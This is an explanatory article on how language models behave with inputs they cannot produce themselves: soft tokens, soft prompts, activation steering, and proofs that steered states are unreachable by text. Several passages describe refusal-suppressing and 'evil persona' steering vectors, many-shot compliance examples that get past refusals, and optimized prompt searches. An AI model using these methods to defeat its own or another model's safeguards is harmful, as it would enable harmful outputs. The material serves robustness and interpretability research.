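# Training and evaluating language models on inputs they could never produce themselves

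## Which inputs a language model can and cannot produce

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. Tokens are a fixed set of text pieces, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. The model adds each new token to its input before it computes the next. In ordinary use, its input is therefore a sequence of tokens, some from a person and the rest sampled by the model.

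Researchers often give language models inputs other than ordinary text. They average several tokens into a vector that matches none of them, change the numbers inside the model while it runs, or use an optimizer to find strings that no person would type. They do this in alignment training (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its output) and robustness testing (checking whether its safeguards survive an attack). In each case they want to learn how the model behaves on ordinary text. How far they can trust the results depends partly on how artificial the input was, and inputs can be artificial in quite different ways.

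### From one token to the next

*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process in a few lines of algebra. In a vocabulary of V tokens, each token starts as a list of V numbers, with a one in its own slot and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying that list by the embedding matrix E, which has one row per token, picks out the token's row. This row is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, an embedding has 2,304 numbers.

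The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a new vector from the previous layer's vectors at that position and earlier ones. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. A final matrix converts the last activation into V scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. People usually divide the scores by a "temperature" first, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the top token. The program draws one token at random according to p, looks up its row in E, and repeats the process.

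The restriction comes from that draw. The model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary but receives only the drawn token as input at the next position, so whatever the layers computed, the next vector to enter them is one of the V rows of E.

An experimenter with access to the running model can get around this. The simplest way is to skip the draw and multiply the probabilities by E. The result, pE, is an average of all the embeddings weighted by how likely each token was, and is called a soft token. *Beyond Hard Masks* (2026) formally defines a soft token as any vector in the convex hull of the token embeddings, meaning any average of them with non-negative weights that sum to one. Some researchers let models reason in soft tokens so that a reasoning step isn't limited to one word. Butt and colleagues also add random noise to the average, which can move it outside the hull.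 A cruder alternative is to feed the last layer's activation back in as the next input. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-1.7B, last-layer activations have about 14 times the norm of the input embeddings.

An input can also bypass the vocabulary altogether. A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that an optimizer adjusts until the model does some task well, while the model's weights stay fixed. These vectors don't have to be in E or be averages of vectors in E. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) is an early source for the method.

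Deeper in the stack, the experimenter can alter activations. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by some strength λ, to the activations at a chosen layer:

steered activation = computed activation + λv

A common way to compute v is to take the mean activation over one set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and subtract the mean over a contrasting set, such as harmless requests. Activation patching replaces part of an activation with the values from another run to see how the output changes.

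Finally, the experimenter can override the sampling step and insert chosen tokens, such as another writer's sentence, a string of junk, or ordinary words split into tokens in an odd way. Every vector that enters the stack is still a row of the embedding matrix E, and only the sequence is unusual.

### A language with three tokens

A two-dimensional example shows what blending and steering do. Suppose a language has three tokens, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (−1, 0). Sampling can supply only one of those three points.

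If the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, the soft token is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.4). Its nearest token is A, at a distance of √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. Its length is about 0.72, while all three tokens have length 1. Averages tend to be shorter than the tokens because they lie inside the shape that the tokens span. In the extreme case, an even blend of A and C is (0, 0), which has zero length and no direction.

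The shrinkage also occurs in real models. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanked-out positions over several passes. The usual soft token in these models mixes the embeddings of the most likely words with the embedding of the blank marker. The word embeddings pointed in fairly similar directions, but their average was nearly perpendicular to the blank marker's embedding, so mixing the two could shorten the vector and rotate it by an unpredictable angle. Because these models repeatedly rescale their vectors, the paper focuses on getting the direction right.

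Every blend of A, B and C lies inside the triangle they form, or on its edge. Now add a steering vector of (0.5, 0.5) to the soft token. The result is (1.1, 0.9), about 0.71 outside the triangle and 0.91 from the nearest token. No choice of weights gets there: the two coordinates of a blend never add up to more than 1, and these add up to 2. (Real steering usually happens at a deeper layer, where there are no token embeddings and so no triangle, only the scatter of activations that text happens to produce. The picture carries over loosely.)

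### How strongly "never" holds

An unaltered model cannot produce soft tokens, soft prompts or altered activations, except in trivial cases such as a soft token with all its weight on one word, which is the same as that word. Only finitely many token sequences fit in a model's context window, and each produces one activation at each layer and position, so the activations that text can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call everything between those points "holes" and prove that steering almost surely lands in one. A vector is reachable if some sequence of real tokens produces it exactly in the unaltered model. If an experimenter patches in a whole activation from another run, that vector is reachable on its own because the other prompt produced it, but its combination with the surrounding activations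 generally is not.

A language model can in principle produce any nonsense string, because softmax never outputs an exact zero and so every token has some probability at every step. But the probabilities are tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens, and their probabilities must sum to one, so the average string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Most have less, since sensible text takes up nearly all of the total. Many deployed systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes such strings impossible in practice.

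Unusual tokenizations belong in the same class. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, called the canonical tokenization, but other token sequences spell the same characters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of these sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, and *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts hundreds for "Hello, world" alone. Training data never contains these other sequences. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenization is in practice the most likely and accounts for almost all of a text's probability.

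Models do sometimes produce non-canonical token sequences, because the small chances of a non-canonical split add up over a long text. Vieira and colleagues estimated how much better Llama 3.1 8B would predict held-out text if it could produce only canonical sequences. The gain was 1.4 bits per string, and by their theorem that gain equals −log₂ of the probability that a complete sample is canonical. That probability is therefore 2^(−1.4), or about 0.38. Roughly six samples in ten would then contain at least one non-canonical split, although the fast test they used to detect such splits occasionally makes mistakes. Any particular non-canonical tokenization of a long text is still extremely improbable.

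A language model can produce text like another author's, but is unlikely to. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, which is near zero when one token dominates and grows as the probability spreads out. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. If we crudely take 1.74 nats as the typical negative log-probability of a token, a given twenty-token stretch of web text has a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, nearly eighty orders of magnitude above that of the average junk string.

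The web-text comparison changes the format and subject matter as well as the author. In a tighter test from the same paper, five chat models were given one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero at 2 billion. The base version of Llama, before its chat training, showed no gap. G. and Lindsey conclude that prefilling, which inserts someone else's words into a model's response, puts the model in an "unfamiliar state" where it may behave differently than it naturally would.

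When asked, some models can report that some of their turns have been replaced. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which some of the assistant's turns had been replaced with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at distinguishing original turns from replaced ones, with an AUROC of 0.80 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the models only had to continue the conversation, almost none mentioned anything odd.

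### Unreachable is not the same as far away

Reachability is a yes-or-no property and doesn't measure how unusual a vector is. In the three-token language, the point (1.001, 0) is very close to token A at (1, 0). No text can produce that point, and it lies outside the triangle, but a model would probably treat it almost exactly like A. Butt and colleagues use similar vectors in practice. At a temperature of 0.0001, their blends are almost identical to single token embeddings except for the added noise.

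Researchers call a vector off-manifold when it is far from the region of vectors that ordinary text produces, and vectors can be off-manifold to different degrees. Mishra and colleagues prove that steered activations are unreachable, but leave open how close they come to reachable ones. That distance is arguably more important than unreachability for judging whether a steering result is evidence about normal behaviour.

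A reachable vector can also be rare in training. Glitch tokens entered the vocabulary because they were common in the text used to build the tokenizer, but they hardly occur in the model's training text, so their embeddings never took on a useful meaning. Anyone can type one, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the erratic output that follows. It also recounts that the first documented glitch tokens, in GPT-2 and GPT-3, clustered near the centre of the embedding space, so a vector can be near the centre even if it rarely appeared in training.

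A model can be trained on inputs it cannot produce. Gemma 3 learned from images as well as text, and an image enters the model as vectors in the places where token embeddings would go. No sampled text could supply those vectors, but they are normal input for Gemma 3.

"Manifold" is a loose word here. In mathematics it means a space that looks flat around every point, with the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) hypothesizes that activations at each layer lie on a smooth manifold, with the token embeddings on the one at the input. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the claim about token embeddings. On a gently curved manifold, the number of tokens within a distance r of a given token should grow as r raised to the manifold's dimension. They counted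 neighbours at increasing distances and looked for sudden changes in that power. All four models they examined (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) failed the test decisively. This makes a smooth sheet with the tokens spread evenly over it a poor picture of the embeddings, but it does not strictly refute the hypothesis, since a sufficiently contorted smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points.

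A manifold description sometimes works better for activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted curved paths to the activations for ordered concepts and steered along them. The model's outputs changed smoothly and stayed close to those of unaltered runs, while steering in a straight line produced outputs far from them. Most studies have no fitted manifold and rely on one of several distance estimates.

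### Measuring the distance

The obvious estimate for an input vector is its distance to the nearest token. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters that turn each moment of a speech recording into a vector and feed it to a frozen language model in place of a token embedding. (They call these vectors soft tokens, though they need not be averages of embeddings.) They compared directions by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma-2-2B, the median cosine was 0.628 between a token and the nearest other token, but only 0.120 to 0.135 between a speech vector and the nearest token.

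Comparing lengths gave a different result. In the Gemma models, the speech vectors were about as long as the average token embedding, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they were nearly 13 times as long. A single distance measure that combines length and direction would hide this.

Gemma-3-4B could use the speech vectors even though they are far from every token, transcribing clean recordings with a word error rate of 2.98%. Its training on images may have helped, but the adapters also worked with the text-only Gemma-2-2B. The adapters were trained to produce vectors that the model responds to usefully, so a random vector just as far from every token would presumably not work.

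People also use the nearest token to read a soft prompt, with mixed results. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* found that the tokens nearest to a learned vector had closely related meanings. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) checked the soft prompts of six models and concluded that a vector's nearest word does not show what the vector learned. One of those soft prompts closed 86.8% of the gap between a student model's predictions and its teacher's, mostly by making the student check intermediate results. Written instructions to check its work, placed in the same position, closed at most 2.1% of the gap.

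Another estimate uses the convex hull, which is the triangle in the example. *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) treats the distance to the hull as a conservative lower bound on how far off-manifold a vector is. This bound is very loose, since it is zero for both the 60/40 blend and the blend of A and C that vanished. *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?* goes further and claims that averaging keeps a vector in-distribution "both in norm and in direction", which is not true in general, even in two dimensions. Averaging is still clearly better than feeding back activations whose norm was 14 times too large, which made training diverge within the first pass over the data.

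To judge how far an altered activation is from natural ones, researchers compare it with a reference set of activations collected from ordinary text. They may measure its distance to the nearest natural activation, or use a distance that rescales each direction by how much natural activations vary along it (the Mahalanobis distance). They may also fit a flat patch to a natural activation's neighbours and measure how far the altered activation lies from that patch (local PCA). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) also compares whole sets of activations using the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn the altered set into the natural one. For three common interventions on activations, this distance was larger than the baseline for natural activations.

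A vector's distance from natural activations does not settle whether a result is misleading. Grant and colleagues point out that a vector can leave the natural region in a direction that the rest of the network ignores, which does no harm to most conclusions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) directly tests whether distance can identify misleading interventions. Liu and Chen planted extra circuits that none of the test prompts activate in four language models, so that they would know when an intervention produced the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing, because the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the sound ones.

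### Why researchers use such inputs

The main advantage of continuous inputs is that they can be optimized with gradients. An optimizer calculates how a small change in the input would affect the output, then changes the input in the direction that helps. Tokens can't be changed slightly, because the vocabulary has nothing between "cat" and "dog", but a continuous line of points connects their embeddings. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) notes that soft prompts make the search for a good prompt a continuous problem, because their vectors don't have to match tokens. A chain of soft tokens without added noise is also differentiable from beginning to end, whereas a random draw at each step would break this.

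Such inputs are also easy to make. Computing a steering vector takes two averages and a subtraction, and applying it takes one addition per position. Mixup averages two training examples, and likewise their labels, to produce a new example that nobody has to write.

Interventions on activations can also isolate a cause. Changing "king" to "queen" in a prompt changes the gender, but also the word's frequency and the words it usually appears with. Patching one part of one activation leaves everything computed up to that point unchanged. Grant and colleagues call such causal interventions perhaps the most powerful approach to understanding what a network's internals encode, and note that they often serve as the final test even for purely correlational methods.

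The risk depends on the use. In alignment training, a developer might train a model on blended text, or use a reward model (a model trained on people's preferences to score responses) to rate it. The risk is that the good behaviour or sensible scores may not persist on ordinary text. In interpretability, the risk is explaining a mechanism that only the intervention activates. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether a successful steering vector recreates an activation that the model naturally uses or produces the same behaviour some other way.

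Robustness testing uses artificial inputs to find out what a model could be made to do. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes measuring how far a model is from a behaviour by counting the optimized vectors needed to bring it out. Someone who has downloaded the model's weights can insert those vectors directly. A user of a hosted chatbot can send only text, so the danger there depends on whether some string of tokens has the same effect.

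## Proofs that no prompt reaches a steered state

Suppose a steering vector makes a chat model comply with a request that it normally refuses. Mishra and colleagues proved, for an idealized model, that almost surely no prompt produces the same internal state. Their proof adapts an earlier theorem about unsteered models and relies on it for most of the argument.

### Different prompts give different activations

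*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model as a whole is almost surely injective, meaning that no two different prompts produce the same last-layer activation at their final token. This holds even though several of the model's components discard information. Layer normalization, for example, rescales every vector to a standard size, so a vector and its double come out almost identical.

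The proof treats the model's weights as a single point θ in a space with one dimension per weight. For two prompts s and s′, it defines

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the activation at the prompt's last token. The function h is zero at exactly those weights for which the two prompts collide, so the question is how much of weight space its zeros take up.

The answer depends on h being real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals a power series (a polynomial that may go on forever, like 1 + x + x²/2 + …). If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. The function max(0, x), common in older neural networks, is not real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative x and then starts to rise.

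Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, its zeros have measure zero, which means that they take up no volume. Similarly, a curve on a sheet of paper has no area, so a point chosen at random on the sheet has probability zero of landing on the curve. Mathematicians say that the point "almost surely" misses, although it is still possible for it to hit the curve.

The function h is real-analytic as long as the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each layer, is real-analytic. The transformer's other operations are additions, multiplications, exponentials and divisions by positive numbers, and combining real-analytic functions in these ways gives another real-analytic function. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all of them use a real-analytic activation function.

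It remains to show that h is not zero everywhere. We only need one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final activations, and it doesn't have to be a sensible language model. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the weights in the layers to zero. Each layer then passes its input through unchanged, so the final activation is just the last token's embedding, and the two tokens can have different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier on, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) can copy the first difference to the last position. The weights that make any one pair of prompts collide therefore form a set of measure zero. Only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, so the same is true for all pairs together, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely avoid every collision.

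The result must also hold after training, which could move the weights onto a collision. A step of gradient descent moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, outside a set of measure zero, this step bends and stretches weight space without flattening any part of it. The set of starting weights that one step would move onto a collision therefore also has measure zero, and the same holds for any finite number of steps.

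"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular released model has no collisions, although a collision would be extremely unlikely. Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two tokens are given the same embedding, any prompts that differ only in those tokens will collide.

The theorem also idealizes training by assuming exact real numbers and plain gradient descent with step sizes below 1. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth versions of optimizers such as Adam, but excludes clipping and low-precision updates, both of which are common in large training runs. The proof's definition of a transformer also leaves out a step that Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 use. These models have activation functions that the theorem allows, but they send each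 token to a few selected sub-networks, and that selection switches abruptly as the weights change.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six models, compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token activations, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The closest pairs were snippets of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end. This is a tiny sample of all possible prompts, but it suggests that ordinary prompts don't collide by accident in real models.

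### Adding a steering vector

Mishra and colleagues write steering as a rule that applies at every position:

r̃(i) = F(r̃(<i), s(i); θ) + λv

F is the function the model uses to compute the activation at position i from the activations at earlier positions and the current token s(i). As before, λv is the scaled steering vector. The tildes mark steered activations. They appear on both sides because the model computes each new activation from earlier activations that steering has already changed.

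A candidate prompt s′ reaches the steered state if its natural activation r′(k), at some position k, equals r̃(i). The positions can differ, since a longer or shorter prompt might do the job. The collision function measures how far the two are from a match:

g(θ, v) = ‖r′(k) − r̃(i)‖²

The rest of the proof follows the method of Nikolaou and colleagues, which is to show that g is real-analytic, find one case where it is not zero, and conclude that its zeros have measure zero.

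The first theorem is about random steering vectors. When v is zero, g reduces to h, which is not zero everywhere, so g isn't either. A random vector therefore almost surely fails to produce a match. A simpler argument also works. At the first token there is no steered history, so a match requires λv to equal the difference between two natural activations. There are only finitely many such differences, so if v is drawn from a continuous distribution, λv equals one of them with probability zero.

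That shortcut fails for the vectors people use in practice. A difference-of-means vector is computed from the model's own activations, so it is not independent of them, and adding it to an activation might produce another natural activation because of how it is constructed. For example, if v is the activation of one harmful prompt minus the activation of one harmless prompt, adding v to the harmless prompt's activation gives exactly the harmful prompt's activation.

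The second theorem rules this out by requiring at least two prompts in each contrasting set. Once the sets are fixed, v is a sum of real-analytic functions of the weights, so g is still real-analytic. Mishra and colleagues again construct weights for which g is not zero. The construction also assumes that prompt lengths vary and that no position has the same token in all the prompts in a set.

Mishra and colleagues say that all practical contrast sets meet these assumptions. Taken literally, the second one fails for the chat models in their own experiments, because the chat format puts the same marker at the start of every prompt. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't quite cover those models, but the proof can probably be repaired. In its simplest case, for example, a final token shared by both sets contributes equally to the two averages and cancels out of v.

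The third theorem lets an adversary guarantee a match at one position by setting v to the gap between the two prompts' activations there. Steering adds the same vector at the next position, so a second match would require exactly the same gap. Suppose the gap is (1, 0) at the first position and (0.9, 0.2) at the next. Adding (1, 0) gives a match at the first position but misses by about 0.22 at the second. Mishra and colleagues prove that the second position almost surely fails to match. This result depends on the vector staying constant, since an experimenter who could choose a new vector for each position could match the other prompt's activations at every one.

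The obstacle in all three theorems is that text is discrete, and not that the layers are unable to compute the steered state. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, allow the inputs to be arbitrary vectors and prove that GPT-style transformers are then surjective, meaning that every possible output comes from some input. The argument for a single component f is short. The model gives f a normalized copy of the input x and adds the result back to x, so the output is x + f(LN(x)). To hit a target y, we need an x that satisfies

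x = y − f(LN(x))

Normalization bounds the size of LN(x), so f(LN(x)) is bounded too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball to itself sends at least one point to itself, which is the x we need. So some sequence of input vectors would produce the steered activations exactly, although the proof gives no efficient way to find it.

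### What an exact match leaves out

The theorems apply to any nonzero steering strength, even one so small that the next-token probabilities barely change. A steered state that no prompt can reach is therefore not evidence that steering has meaningfully changed the model's output.

Natural activations are finite in number, but there are so many that some could still lie very close to a steered one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose their activations were spread as evenly as possible through a ball in 4,096 dimensions, the size of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B. Every point in the ball would then have a natural activation within about 10^(−5,000/4,096), or one seventeenth, of the ball's radius, according to a rough volume calculation that is not in the paper. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, the fraction falls to about 10^−156.

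Real activations cluster, so the true gaps must be much larger than that. But finiteness alone doesn't determine their size, which has to be measured for each model. A more useful theorem would give a minimum distance between steered and natural activations and show that a difference of that size affects the output.

Prompts might produce the same text as a steered state even if their activations are far from it. If the program always picks the most likely token, each token has a region of activation space where every activation produces it. Nikolaou and colleagues added "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, and the models predicted "dog" every time. In Llama-3.1-8B's last layer, the closest two of these activations were still 6.2 apart, about ten times the smallest distance in the main test.

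Exact equality is too strict a standard for comparing behaviour, whether it applies to activations or to next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the injectivity proof in which different prompts almost surely give different probabilities too.

Mishra and colleagues write in a figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their theorems support this if "behavior" means the sequence of internal states, but their own experiments contradict it if "behavior" means the text the model writes. They showed Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a harmful response that steering had produced and told the model to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones, so the same words can come from different internal states. They point out that this is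 not a way to break a model's safeguards, since the prompt already contains the harmful text.

The paper also advises against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that a prompt could do the same. This advice is sound, but the theorem adds little support for it, because a prompt that gets harmful instructions out of a model is dangerous whether or not it recreates the steered state. The paper's direct comparison of how often steering and prompting succeed as attacks is more relevant evidence.

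### When the numbers are rounded

Computers round activations instead of storing them as exact real numbers. Rounding maps a whole region of different values to one value, so collisions no longer have to have measure zero. The proofs don't cover this rounding, and Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't cover quantization, which means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits.

Neither paper counts the possible activations and prompts, but a short calculation shows how far the guarantee can weaken. A 16-bit number has at most 2^16 values, so an activation of 4,096 such numbers has at most 2^65,536 values, or about 10^19,728. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each extra token multiplies the number of prompts by 10^5.

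| Prompt length in tokens | Number of prompts | Prompts per possible activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^5,000 | 10^−14,728 |
| 4,000 | 10^20,000 | 10^272 |
| 128,000 | 10^640,000 | 10^620,272 |

At 1,000 tokens, there are far more possible activations than prompts. If the prompts' activations were scattered at random, the chance that any of them hit a given steered activation would be about 10^−14,728. Prompts start to outnumber activations at just under 4,000 tokens. Beyond that length, some prompts must share an activation at their last position, so injectivity fails. Counting can then no longer rule out that some prompt hits the steered activation, but it doesn't prove that one does, because the prompts' activations could all lie in a small part of the space.

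Matching a whole steered run is much harder than matching one position. Each additional position multiplies the number of possible activation sequences by another 10^19,728. Over 33 consecutive positions, there are more possible sequences than the 10^640,000 prompts of 128,000 tokens. In rounded arithmetic, a long prompt might therefore reproduce a steered state at one or a few positions, but a match over a whole paragraph is extremely unlikely unless the model has special structure that favours it.

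These thresholds assume that activations use every available combination of bits, but real activations don't. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models, compared them across large sets of prompts, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. A 4-bit activation with 4,096 entries has about 10^4,932 possible values, far more than any experiment could cover, so collisions among ordinary prompts mean that natural activations are concentrated in a small fraction of those values.

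*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token activations of two distinct prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts grow longer. The activations still differ under the exact theorem, but the difference eventually becomes too small for the computer's number format to represent, and the model can't tell the prompts apart.

Quantizing only the weights seems to do less harm, since the activations can keep finer precision. Nikolaou and colleagues stored the weights of several models in 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. In the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest last-layer distance was 2.28, compared with 1.27 at full precision.

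Mishra and colleagues tested steering itself on a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They compared the steered activations with those from every possible token at each position, and with those from prompts that began with up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. None came close to matching. However, they used only ten test prompts for each steering vector, and such a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. The result makes an easy match in a 4-bit model unlikely, but it doesn't restore the guarantee lost to rounding.

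## Attempts to find text that matches an artificial input

The proofs rule out an exact match between a steered activation and a natural one, but they don't establish how close a prompt can get. To find out, researchers search for real text that comes close to reproducing an artificial vector, then measure the remaining difference. They can measure the distance between the target vector and the one the text produces, or compare what the model writes in the two cases. These two measures often give conflicting results.

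A failed search is weak evidence that no matching text exists, unless the same method finds a match when there is one. One way to check this is to run the method on activations from a known prompt and see whether it returns that prompt.

### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Nikolaou and colleagues based a search method called SipIt on their proof that different prompts give different activations. It needs the activations at every position in one layer. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at the second position, and so on to the end.

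Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt computes the first activation for each of the three tokens and finds that only a matches. It then computes the second activation for "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that only "a b" matches. This takes at most six trials. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it takes at most a million trials, although there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

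SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, including some random strings, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. In a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, SipIt had to try only about 270 of the 128,000 tokens per position. If the activations contain small errors, SipIt provably still finds the right token as long as the error is less than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' activations at that position.

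Nikolaou and colleagues gave the same GPT-2 task to HardPrompts, an older method that uses gradients to optimize a whole prompt. It recovered none of the prompts, even though an exact match existed every time. Without another method, researchers might have taken this failure as evidence that no matching prompt existed.

### Running SipIt on steered activations

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They chose small models because trying every token at every position takes a lot of compute. They tested two steering vectors, one that suppressed refusals and one that gave the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. Processing many candidates at once introduces small numerical errors, so they accepted a token if its distance was about a tenth of the next-closest token's.

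SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt.

SipIt tests every token in the vocabulary at that position, so its failure shows that, in these cases, no prompt matches the steered run position by position from the start. But a prompt with extra text in front could produce the same activations at later positions, and SipIt would miss it because it assumes that the two prompts have the same length.

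Mishra and colleagues then had SipIt accept the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match. The nearest tokens usually reproduced the original prompt exactly, and otherwise only a few tokens differed. Without steering, the models responded to these reconstructed prompts with their usual unsteered answers. Even with strong steering, the nearest tokens stayed close to the original prompt.

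They take this as a sign that steering shifts activations in ways that no other prompt can imitate. Some algebra suggests a more modest reading. Let a be the natural activation for the original token, b the activation for another token at the same position, and u the direction from a to b (a vector of length 1). The steered activation a + λv is closer to b than to a only if

λ(v · u) > ‖b − a‖ / 2

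For b to become the nearest token, steering has to move the activation more than half the distance from a to b. Only the part of the movement in b's direction counts, however large the rest is. If a is at (0, 0, 0), b is at (1, 0, 0) and steering moves the activation from a to (0, 0, 10), the activation is 10 from a and about 10.05 from b, so a is still the nearest token. The original prompt can therefore be the nearest text without describing the steered state well.

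SipIt's guarantee also covers only exact matches, where a wrong token at any position rules out the whole prompt. When no prompt matches exactly, picking the nearest token at each step may miss a prompt that is closer overall.

### Adding demonstrations to the prompt

Mishra and colleagues dropped the equal-length assumption in a second experiment. A prompt containing many examples of compliance with harmful requests can get a model to comply with another one, as the refusal vector also does. They put between 1 and 64 such examples, with responses produced by steering, before each test request. They then fed the model the steered response to the test request and compared its activations with those from steering at the same words.

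In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples and moved further away as examples were added, even though the model stopped refusing once it had 32 to 64 examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that demonstrations and steering get past refusal by different internal means. In the other models, the distance rose only slightly and the success rates followed different patterns, but the activations never came close to matching the steered ones.

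The behavioural half of this result is weaker than it looks, because the success rate counts any response without a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In the published sample for 64 examples, the model was asked for a program to hack into a network and offered "a social media program to promote a secure network". That isn't a refusal, but it doesn't match what steering produced, which was a supposed hacking program.

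The distances are hard to interpret too. The baseline had no prefix, so part of the increase may come from putting a lot of text in front of the request. A comparison with 64 harmless examples would separate the effect of the added length from the effect of the examples' content. Euclidean distance also weights all directions equally, including any that later layers don't use. Suppose the unsteered activation is at (0, 0), the steered one is at (2, 0), and the examples move the unsteered one to (1, 3). It is now halfway there along the steering direction, but its distance from the steered activation has grown from 2 to 3.16. If later layers ignore the second coordinate, the examples have brought the model closer to the steered state.

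Prompts and steering vectors probably act differently inside the model. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) shows that the effect of an added instruction can be written exactly as a change to the activations. That change depends on the instruction, the original prompt and all the response tokens so far, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether prompts and steering vectors are equivalent at a more abstract level.

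### Optimizing a prompt

Mishra and colleagues also made preliminary attempts with two optimizers. One was GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a model's performance. They used it to look for prompts that would reproduce steered responses, and it tended to produce prompts containing part of the steered response and an instruction to continue from there. In the published example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused.

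Mishra and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which puts a soft prompt, made of trained vectors, in front of the request. The theorems about steering don't cover soft prompts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct didn't reproduce the steered responses with any prefix of 1 to 15 vectors. The best prefix for the hacking request had four vectors and produced a fragment of networking code. When the researchers replaced those vectors with their nearest tokens, they got two Czech words, and the model refused as usual.

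A failed optimization doesn't show that there is nothing to find. A text prompt telling the same model to copy a steered response did work, so inputs with the desired output do exist. (Such a prompt can be much longer than 15 vectors, which may be why prefix tuning missed an equivalent.)

Searching for text is difficult even with a much easier target. *ContextBench* (2025) tests methods for finding fluent text that strongly activates one chosen internal feature, which is far easier than matching thousands of numbers at once. *ADAPT* (2026) proposes another such method and describes how optimization gets stuck on gibberish prompts that no small change improves.

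### Nearest tokens can spell anything

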